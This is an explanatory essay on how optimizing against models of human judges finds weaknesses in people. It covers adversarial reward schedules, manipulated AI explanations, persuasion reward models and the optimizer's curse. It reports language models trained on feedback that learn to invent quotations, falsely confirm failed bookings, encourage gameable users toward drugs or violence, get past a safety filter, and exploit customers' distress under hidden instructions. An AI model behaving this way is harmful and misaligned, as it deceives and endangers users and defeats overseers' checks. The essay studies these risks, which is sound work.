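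A transfer test begins with a model fitted to records of what people did. Researchers freeze its parameters and use an optimizer to find the input that moves the model's output furthest in a chosen direction. They then give this input to new people and compare their responses with those of people who received an ordinary input. Suppose the optimizer finds a page about the bus timetable that the model predicts residents will rate at 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a plain page. If new residents rate the two pages at 0.8 and 0.5, their susceptibility S is 0.3 and the model's susceptibility Ŝ is 0.4, so three quarters of the predicted effect transferred and the rest was model error. If the residents had rated both pages at 0.5, the whole predicted effect would have been model error.

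An optimizer uses any weakness it can find in a model of a human judge, including those that people don't share. If the model had many weaknesses of that kind, most of the inputs the optimizer found would have no effect on people. An exploit that also works on people is therefore good evidence that they have the same weakness, and if they do, making the model more accurate won't remove it.

Transfer doesn't quite prove that the model learned the weakness from people. Both might have it for another reason, such as lacking the information needed to recognize a misleading claim. Knowing where the model's data came from, and whether an exploit built for a different kind of judge works equally well, helps distinguish these explanations. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may be wrong about people in general or the new participants may differ from the ones it was fitted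 to.

### Steering choices with rewards and timing

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran such tests with three simple games. For each game they trained a recurrent neural network to predict what a player would do next. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one round to the next, so it can learn how a player's earlier experiences affect later choices. These networks were tiny, with 3 to 10 units.

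They then froze the network's parameters and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary received a reward when the network behaved as the researchers wanted. They trained the adversary on the network because training it on people would have taken far too long.

In the choice game, a player repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. Before each pick, the adversary decides which squares would give a reward, and the player's result follows that decision. The adversary tries to make the player favor one square, the target. It can't assign a reward to the target every time, because it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

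The network had learned from the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. When the adversary faced new players, the network ran alongside each game and updated its state with the player's real choices and rewards. The adversary used that state to choose where to put the next reward. The 157 new players chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the network in simulated games. Relative to an even split of 50 percent, the adversary gained 20 points on people and 26.4 on the network, so about three quarters of the effect transferred. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from differences between the people who supplied the data and those who took the test.

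In simulated games, the adversary assigned rewards to the target when the player was likely to pick it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to pick that one. In one game it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled on it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards when the player would not see them. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which left rewards for later without much weakening the habit. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

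Another simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing and return to the target. The adversary learned to assign a reward to the other square just after each of these visits, so the player missed it. The player therefore had an accurate record of their own rewards but a badly misleading impression of the two squares, which were assigned rewards equally often.

The response game tests self-control over 350 trials. Players press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in 10 percent of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about how a particular player was doing. Players made an average of 11.7 errors with its ordering, about 23 percent more than the 9.5 they made with a random one.

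People in the original data had made more errors on the rare symbol as the game went on, so the adversary moved rare symbols toward the end. It did not put them all there, probably because players who see many rare symbols in a short stretch become alert to them. The effect is small, but the adversary had few ways to influence the players.

In the third game, which is about trust, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, which encouraged people to invest, then cut them sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

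Another version tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the investor hands over 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and sending back 10 leaves each of them with 20. If the investor hands over only 4, the trustee receives 12 while the investor still has 16, so no repayment can close the gap. This adversary therefore also had to win people's trust early, and it reduced the difference in earnings. The same method can serve fair or unfair outcomes because the frozen network only predicts what people will do.

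| Game | People used to fit the model | People tested | Without the trained adversary | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 50% target choices if even | 70% target choices |
| Response | 770 | 139 | 9.5 errors | 11.7 errors |
| Trust, maximum earnings | 232 | 209 | Random repayments | Adversary earns more |
| Trust, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Random repayments | Smaller gap in earnings |

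The adversaries controlled rewards, repayments and the order of symbols. They didn't use words, and no player judged an outcome from a description of it. The results show that a search on a frozen model can find weaknesses in how people learn and respond, but not how well such a search would work with a page about bus stops.

Dezfouli and colleagues also warn of extrapolation error, meaning that the network can predict people poorly in situations that ordinary games never produce. They kept their networks small partly for this reason. They suggest that experimenters test the adversary's inputs on people, add the results to the data, retrain the model, and repeat until people behave as intended. They conjecture that this will often succeed. For an agent scored by the model, each round of retraining would replace exploits that work only on the model with ones that also work on people.

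### An adversary built for one learner fails on another

These tricks might work on any learner, in which case their success would be little evidence that the network had captured anything particular to people. Dezfouli and colleagues checked this with a Q-learner, a simple algorithm that estimates what each option is worth and updates the estimate after every reward. They generated choices from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, fitted a network to them and trained an adversary against that network. The network chose the target 73.8 percent of the time and the Q-learning algorithm chose it 73.4 percent of the time, so almost the whole effect transferred in this case.

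They then swapped the two adversaries. Dezfouli and colleagues report both swapped tests on the fitted networks:

| Adversary trained against | Target choices by the model of people | Target choices by the model of a Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| The model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| The model of a Q-learner | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary does well against the learner it was built for, but against the other learner it gets only slightly more than half of the choices to go to the target. The Q-learner's adversary instead gives the target a few rewards in the first half of the game and the other square none, which is enough to keep a Q-learner choosing the target 70 to 80 percent of the time. Later it gives the other square its rewards while adding more to the target to cancel their effect.

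So the exploits depend on the particular learner, and the 70 percent result with real players is hard to explain unless the network had learned something specific about how people choose. But the 58.1 percent figure comes from the network that stood in for people. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test the Q-learner's adversary on real players, who might have resisted it more or less than the network did.

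The choices of the 484 people came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), whose *From choice architecture to choice engineering* launched a competition on the same problem. Teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices, some using quantitative models and others using psychological rules of thumb. Loewenstein, in *Towards Choice Engineering*, reports that the quantitative approach was the most effective, and proposes such contests as a new way to compare cognitive models. If a model fits past choices well but the schedules designed with it fail to bias people's choices, the model probably leaves out something about how people choose.

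A detailed model may not be necessary, though. The designers of one entry, RaCaS, started from the idea that people are drawn to an option whose rewards follow a pattern. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the entry led people to choose the target 69.8 percent of the time and beat every other entry in a competition with 3,521 participants. It isn't clear how to reconcile this with Loewenstein's summary. The figure is very close to Dezfouli and colleagues' 70 percent, although the two experiments weren't run side by side. An agent might learn such a simple regularity from a model of people or from a book about them.

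Some people are also easier to steer than others. In the 2026 conference paper *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fit even smaller networks, with four units, to behavior in the two-squares and response games. They look for fixed points, the leanings a network settles into if the same thing keeps happening to it. Under an adversary, the leaning after an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a scale where zero is indifference. If the scale is log-odds, the probability of picking one of the squares rose from about 44 to 75 percent.

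A person's leanings before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues classify 36 percent of the subjects as resistant and find that these people were nearly indifferent at the start. They propose checking the records of a platform's users for leanings that drift outside the normal range. The conference lists two versions of the abstract, which differ on whether an adversary changes the whole set of leanings or only certain ones. Neither version reports a new trial on people, so the paper offers a possible explanation of why some people are easier to steer but adds no transfer result.

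### Weaknesses shared without copying

Researchers had tested transfer earlier with pictures. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, using a search on an image-recognition network, so that the network mislabels it. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that alterations that fooled many different networks also influenced people who saw the pictures only for an instant. People with more time had seemed immune to such alterations.

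The later paper *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) found that the alterations affect people too, but disrupt recognition far more in networks. In the terms used here, S is above zero but Ŝ is many times larger, so most of what the search finds is the model's own error.

These experiments can also make people and networks look more alike than they are. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) points out that a network may choose among 1,000 labels while a person in an experiment chooses among a handful. One meaningless image contains a bright orange curve, and a network confidently labels it a volcano. If the other choices were "shoe" and "piano", people might pick "volcano" by elimination. The researchers therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, because those objects share the orange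 curve.

Image networks usually learn from the correct labels of pictures, not from the mistakes people make at a glance, so a weakness they share with people probably comes from the pictures or the task. The networks in Dezfouli and colleagues' games learned from people's choices, good and bad, and a reward model learns from people's ratings in the same way. When something that sways one of these models also sways people, that is better evidence that the model has the weakness because it predicts people accurately.

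### From rewards to explanations and words

The experiment closest to a page about a bus plan concerns the explanations that AI systems give for their advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin had people make yes-or-no judgments with the help of an AI recommendation. In different tasks, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year based on a short profile, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with a list showing how much each feature, such as age or education, had supposedly counted for or against it.

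Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small network to predict those decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65 to 79 percent of the time. They then searched for the explanation that the network predicted was most likely to produce the decision they wanted. They kept the recommendation the same and required the weights in the new explanation to add up in its favor.

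One version aimed to make people treat two groups unequally, for example by judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. New participants saw either manipulated explanations or ordinary ones. On one of Li and Yin's two fairness measures, the manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the toxicity task, the difference was marginal. People rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones, so most apparently did not notice the manipulation.

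Li and Yin also used the network to steer people toward the decision most likely to be correct, and accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. So a model that mispredicts a fifth to a third of individual decisions can still guide a search to explanations that work on new people. But these explanations were false, since they no longer described how the AI system had reached its recommendation. The presentations in M(w) have to be true, and an agent limited to true explanations would have fewer to choose from.

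Advertising provides a test in everyday life with ordinary text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta describe how they trained a language model for the company's tool that rewrites advertisers' copy. They collected past ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which version had drawn more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text that the reward model scored highly. They added a penalty on length because the text otherwise grew too long.

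For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either this model or one trained only to imitate good ads. The click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, was 6.7 percent higher with this model, equivalent to a rise from, say, 3.0 to 3.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues measured the response of real Facebook users, so at least some of what the model learned from predicted clicks also worked on people.

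The gain may not come entirely from more persuasive wording. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them. Those with the new model also created 18.5 percent more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to pick the best performer from. A click shows only that a text attracted interest, and the better text may have done so by telling people more clearly what was for sale.

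Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured changes in political opinion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's belief. At every turn of a new conversation, the AI persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. British participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, on the same 100-point scale as in the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers.

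With openly available models, choosing replies this way moved people 2.32 points further than sending an unselected reply. A small model that had moved people by about 6 points now moved them by about 9, roughly as much as a far larger commercial model. With leading commercial models, the selection made no difference in one experiment and added 0.8 points in the next, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may be more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

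Persuasive text found using a model also worked on people, although the gains were modest. The search was also weak, since it only picked the best of a dozen or so drafts. Training a persuader to imitate 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations produced no significant gain, so the reward model had learned something that imitation missed. Part of what it learned may have been to favor replies with more facts. With the openly available models, the selected replies made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and more claims were again associated with more persuasion. Across the study, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

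### Wrong answers that convince

Becoming more persuasive does the most harm when the agent is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a language model with a reward model, which stands in for human judgment, makes its wrong answers more convincing to people. They expected it could, because a language model that learns to exploit weaknesses the reward model shares with people will mislead people too.

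In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the language model wrote short programs. There was too little data to train a reward model for programs, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

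That rule is a crude but fairly accurate model of a human judge. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, while two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. Actual correctness predicted people's verdicts less well, at 0.49.

After the model was trained, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.

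| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs, but barely more of the outputs were correct. The evaluators worked as carefully as before, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained models invented more believable quotations, picked out supporting passages and contradicted themselves less. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

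Other researchers later examined the published code and dispute what the story results show. The reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't tell a correct argument from a plausible one. The language model was given only the beginning. The critics estimated, with the help of another AI model, that in more than 86 percent of cases the beginning didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. A language model that lacks the information to answer correctly can only learn to make its answers sound correct.

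The critics reran the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, to more than 70 percent. When they cut the story short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose. So the result also depended on the language model or the prompts. The critics did not repeat the tests on people, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

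Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that many developers also cut inputs short to save computing power. The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training would lead to misleading answers. The critique weakens the evidence of transfer much less, because the arguments misled evaluators even though they had the whole story. But it does cast doubt on the claim that the reward models copied this weakness from people. A judge that has never seen the story will accept invented quotations whether or not it has learned from human ratings, while people with three minutes to read several thousand words have trouble checking quotations because they lack time.

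The programming result is better evidence of copying, because Wen and colleagues based the reward on a habit they had observed in people. Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests, although the model had never seen them. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely even more on testing. The critics found shortened inputs here too, in about a third of the problems, and a length limit that may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun this experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The size of the effect remains uncertain because there were only ten evaluators.

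## What happens when an agent searches for the highest rating

The AI persuader that Hackenburg and colleagues tested picked each reply from only a dozen or so drafts. A capable agent could compare thousands or millions. In a search that large, mistakes that rarely matter in ordinary judging can determine which draft the agent submits.

Suppose a modeled resident rates 99 of every 100 pages about bus plans correctly and overrates the other by 4 points. On randomly chosen pages, the average error is 0.04 points, and a developer who checked 50 of them would have a 61 percent chance of finding no errors. If an agent compares n pages describing equally good plans and submits the one with the highest rating, it will submit an overrated page whenever the n pages include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

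| Pages compared | Chance that the winner is overrated | Expected error in its rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 4.00 |

The modeled resident is equally accurate in every row, and only the size of the search changes.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest rating tends to be overrated, and the expected error grows with the number of options compared. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It affects even a judge whose ratings are right on average. Suppose two plans are each worth 5, and the judge is equally likely to rate each of them one point too high or one point too low. There are four equally likely pairs of ratings. In three of them at least one plan gets a 6, and in the fourth both get a 4. The higher rating therefore averages

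(6 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 5.5,

which is half a point too high. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top rating is too high by an average of 1.5 points among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000.

A more accurate model has less error of its own for a search to find, but it still reproduces the person's errors. If the real resident overrates one page in 100 by 4 points, even a perfect model of the resident would give the same numbers as those in the table.

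An overrated winner isn't necessarily a bad choice. In these examples all the plans were equally good, so the agent lost nothing by picking an overrated one. As with framing, the harm comes when errors favor worse plans over better ones. If the plans' true values also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winner among 100 plans will have a rating about 3.5 points above average. Half of that lead is error and half is real value. With 1,000 plans, the real half rises from about 1.8 to 2.3 points, so a larger search still finds better plans.

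The paper that named the curse also proposed a correction, which discounts high ratings according to how good plans usually are and how unreliable the ratings are. In the last example, this would halve the winner's lead. The discount changes which plan wins only if some ratings are less reliable than others, as they would be if pictures affected ratings of paint more than ratings of evening buses. But someone has to estimate how reliable each rating is, and a wide enough search will find plans for which that estimate is too high.

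### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

A thought experiment from 2014 considers an extreme case of this search. People have confined a superintelligent, malicious AI so that it can only design possible futures and show them for approval. If the people approve a future, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI has to be honest about how to bring that future about, so it can do harm only by choosing what to show. It would design a *siren world*, a future that looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering.

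An agent could design a future that passes inspection despite being horrible, because an inspection is far simpler than a world. The inspectors have their values, some statistics they trust and a habit of following up anything that looks odd, but a whole future could contain many horrors that none of these would reveal. The agent could even use the inspectors' doubts. It might make the world look strange and a little frightening at first, then resolve each doubt in a way that seemed to teach the inspectors something about their own values.

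The malicious AI is unnecessary. If it could design a siren world, that world is among the possible futures, and a search through all of them for the one people would rate highest may find it without anyone intending to deceive. Christiano's 2012 proposal, in which an AI maximizes a simulated person's verdict on possible worlds, inspired the example. The siren world would get its high rating even if the simulated person were a perfectly accurate, fixed model.

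A bad future can get a higher rating than a good one without hiding anything. So even if good futures outnumber siren worlds, which need extra machinery to hide suffering, the search may still choose a bad one. A *marketing world* is a future designed entirely to impress its inspectors, and it may be poor in every respect they don't reward. Imagine two rulers competing for the highest score on a measure of happiness. One has happy subjects who live as they please, while the other has puppets that can display any feeling on command. The second ruler will probably win, because happy people don't spend all their time showing possible observers that they are happy.

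Adding rounds of inspection only changes which tests the winning future has to pass. If a computer screens futures by a summary statistic and then runs detailed checks, and a person reviews the finalists, the search will favor futures that score well on the statistic, pass the checks, and impress the person.

One critic doubted that marketing worlds would be so bad, because the things people value depend on each other. It would be hard to achieve a future that scored well on wealth, liberty, education and happiness at once without making it good in other ways too. The critic accepted that a powerful enough malicious designer could get around any finite list of such measures, so the objection is stronger against marketing worlds than against siren worlds.

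### Whether the top-rated option is the best bet

Another critic argued that even if the top-rated future is a marketing world, people should still choose it, because their ratings are their best estimate of what is good. That future is probably not the very best one, but this is no reason to think it is bad, and a random future with a lower rating should be worse on average. The reply was that making a future look good takes resources. An orchard planted to grow as many bananas as possible probably has no apples, and a future designed to look as good as possible will have given up anything that doesn't improve how it looks.

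Each side is right about some kinds of error. When errors follow a bell curve like the one above, the top-rated plan is the best bet however many plans the agent compares. But it can be a very bad bet when a few plans have enormous errors. In another invented example, one plan in 100 is good, worth 8 and rated 8. One in 10,000 is a showpiece, worth 1 but rated 10. The rest are worth 4 and rated 4.

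| Plans compared | Chance that a showpiece wins | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 1.0 |

A larger search helps at first because it is more likely to include a good plan. The expected value peaks at 7.7, when the agent compares about 400 plans. Beyond that, the growing chance of finding a showpiece outweighs the benefit, and an agent that compares 10,000 plans does worse than one that picks at random.

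Nobody knows which example is closer to how people respond to persuasion. Researchers have tested only small searches on real people, and these produced moderate effects, as we would expect in either case. A much larger search would be needed to find out whether a few presentations are far more persuasive than all the others.

### Settling for good enough

The remedy proposed in the 2014 argument is to search less hard. An agent that *satisfices* sets a standard for what is good enough and picks at random from the options that meet it. With a standard of 8 in the example above, the agent would pick a showpiece about one time in 100, and the expected value of its choice would be 7.9, higher than any number in the table. A commenter suggested a simpler rule, taking the first acceptable option, which would do equally well here and require looking at about 100 plans on average.

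But the standard has to be low enough. If the agent accepted only plans rated 9 or above, every plan it chose would be a showpiece. Satisficing therefore works best for someone who already knows roughly where the ratings stop being trustworthy. Critics also worry that some plans could meet even a sensible standard by dangerous means, such as building another powerful AI to do the work.

The agent could also consider fewer options. A thousand random futures would almost certainly not include a siren world, but they probably wouldn't include a good future either. The 2014 argument includes a proposal to consider only realistic options. If people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. That is a tiny fraction of all possible futures, and because the decisions are real and important, the combinations are much more likely to include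 a good future than 34 million random ones. But the decisions can't include whether to switch on an AI that searches for the highest rating, because that AI would carry out the large search the limit was supposed to prevent.

One reader was horrified by the approach because it amounts to knowingly pursuing the wrong goal and hoping to be bad at it. The reply was that nobody has the right goal to use instead. A designer with a reliable measure of value loses something by satisficing, but one who has only a model of a persuadable person may gain a great deal.

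### Agents that aim at the rating

In the examples so far, a search finds the judge's mistakes by chance. An argument from 2022 concerns agents that look for them deliberately. It applies to any system in which one part proposes plans with the sole aim of getting a high grade from another part. The grader can be part of the agent. It can be a prediction of how Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, so a fixed model of a resident counts too.

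In a parable that illustrates the argument, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him want whatever she would rate as hard work. He builds a mental model of her, uses it to rate each plan and picks the plan with the highest rating. At first he works hard. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that his model gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. Eventually he is cleverer than any human, and discovers that if he writes a certain row of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. In the other version, the mother makes him want to work hard, so he has no reason to write the scribbles.

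The first boy exploits only his own model of his mother, so he would behave the same way if the model's parameters were fixed. Proponents of the argument add that the problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values. An agent that wants a high grade for planting flowers has the same reason to fool its grader as one that wants a high grade for improving the world.

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, is one of the designs the argument's proponents have in mind. If Arthur can choose among only a handful of simple actions, his model of Hugh, the human judge, has few to misjudge. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, they expect a clever enough Arthur to find paragraphs that exploit the model. They also doubt that giving the judge more time would help. They argue that even if improved humans spent 5,000 years evaluating each plan, some possible plan would impair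 their thinking and get them to give it a huge rating. A critic answered that careful evaluators could spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves before they looked at the plan, and report an error if they still felt unsafe. The proponents think this would fail unless the procedure was completely robust. One of them is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90 percent confident that nobody will do so even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

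They conclude that developers should build agents that care about the outcome itself, like the second boy. Critics asked how developers would do this. A mother who rewards what looks like hard work may raise a boy who loves difficulty for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, trainers who reward an AI for a picture of a diamond, mistaking it for a real one, may get an AI that wants pictures of diamonds. An agent with slightly wrong values will search for plans that satisfy them as hard as the first boy searches for high ratings. On this view, both designs face the same problem of selecting strongly for something slightly different from what people wanted, and developers would need good ratings during training to avoid it.

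The proponents answered that an agent with values of its own doesn't seek out evaluation errors. An agent that wants diamonds might stumble on a plan that fools its own judgment, but it would prefer to avoid such plans because they would leave it with fewer diamonds. An agent that wants a high rating, by contrast, is looking for those plans. The proponents also think imperfect values don't have to lead to disaster, since someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds.

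The critics weren't satisfied, because an agent can avoid only the errors it can notice. Suppose a diamond maker finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. Its search for efficiency has led it to a case that its concept of diamond doesn't settle, so it has to work on strengthening the concept. People don't try to deceive themselves, and they consider only a few plans at a time, but they still join cults and fall for scams. A very capable AI would need to search at least as much as a human society does. One proponent accepted cults as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

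People also disagreed about whether it is hopeless to defend a judge against applicants who want a high rating. One side pointed to charitable funders, who read proposals from people who want their money. Funders respond to the risk of being fooled by evaluating proposals more carefully, and nobody thinks their work is hopeless. The other side replied that funders have to deal with the applicants they get, but anyone who could design the applicants would not make them care about the funder's opinion above everything else.

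The argument is strongest against an agent that chooses among plans by their predicted ratings, because such an agent is designed to seek high ratings. The critics' replies show that other designs have problems too, but that doesn't make this one safe. As its proponents say, the argument does not cover agents whose developers use ratings only during training. Such an agent may end up wanting high ratings, good outcomes or something else. But training is also a search for high ratings, and it can find ways to manipulate a judge whatever the agent ends up wanting.

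### Training against users who can be gamed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this using other language models to simulate users and rate a chatbot's replies. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. The researchers trained it toward the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process. The chatbot generated replies by its usual random sampling, with no special method for finding manipulative ones, and training made the highly rated replies more common.

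Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In a third, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage them.

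It's unlikely that everyone who talks to a therapist would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with as few as 2 percent of users doing so. They call these users "gameable". The users' descriptions included hints about their character, such as that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the gameable users but still gave the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the gameable users weren't described as gullible.

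Suppose two out of 100 users are gameable. They give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 points, but encouraging the two gameable users and giving the rest sound advice earns 100, so training would find the second strategy.

| What the chatbot does | Points from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
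| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 100 |

A chatbot that treated everyone alike would learn to give sound advice, but one that can tell users apart gets the last two points by harming the two people who are easiest to harm. Tests that average over many users are unlikely to reveal this harm. The chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

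Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often nudged users away from making one, which the filter was worse at catching. As in the argument about marketing worlds, training favored behavior that got past both the user and the filter. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

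These results show that even a simple search finds manipulative replies when a judge rewards them, and can find them when very few judges do. They don't show that accuracy made the judges manipulable, because Williams and colleagues designed the gameable users to reward harmful replies. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback, which is plausible, but they ran no experiments with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

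The booking task is somewhat closer to the argument about accuracy. Real customers can't see that a booking has failed, just as the error messages are hidden in Lang and colleagues' example, so a false confirmation could fool both the customers and an accurate model of them.

The experiment also suggests that how an agent can manipulate a modeled judge depends on whether the model represents one person or many. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid raters who score it, so it can use only tricks that work on raters in general. A reward model that pools many people's choices limits an agent in a similar way. If developers instead built a separate model of each resident, an agent that knew which resident would read a page could tailor the page to that resident's weaknesses.

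Language models can target vulnerable people even without this kind of training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models advise customers on everyday choices, such as whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They recorded which option each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to get the customer to choose the other one. Fourteen of the models followed the instruction, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money to argue for that option. One told a customer that the smaller voucher was the better choice because money was so tight.

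Among the nine openly available models, the instruction raised the share of replies that pushed the company's option from 14 to 54 percent. The share reached 69 percent when the instruction also offered 100 points for success and told the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. But one recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in no more than about 2 percent of replies under any instruction. Jiang and colleagues produced the behavior with an instruction, not a search against a judge, and didn't measure whether customers would give in. The results suggest that a search starting from one of these models wouldn't have to develop the tactic from scratch, because the model already uses it when given a reason to.

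### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to persuade a simulated audience that nobody had designed to be gullible. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different characters, who compared two messages, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou trained each model to write more like the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

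They then compared each trained model with its original on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harmful content, and agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 examples. The abstract pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in deception from different training runs. The table pairs results from the same run, using the second version of the training. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50 percent.

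| Task and model | Gain with the audience (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The best-known result is a 189 percent increase in disinformation on social media, alongside a 7.5-point gain in engagement. Even after training, though, fewer than 5 percent of that model's posts contained disinformation. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, so success with this audience didn't always depend on deception.

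Many of the false statements were small. One pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the article had said at least 78. The audience saw only the messages, not the descriptions or articles, so it had no direct way to penalize an invented detail. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might penalize fabrication, which could reduce the effect.

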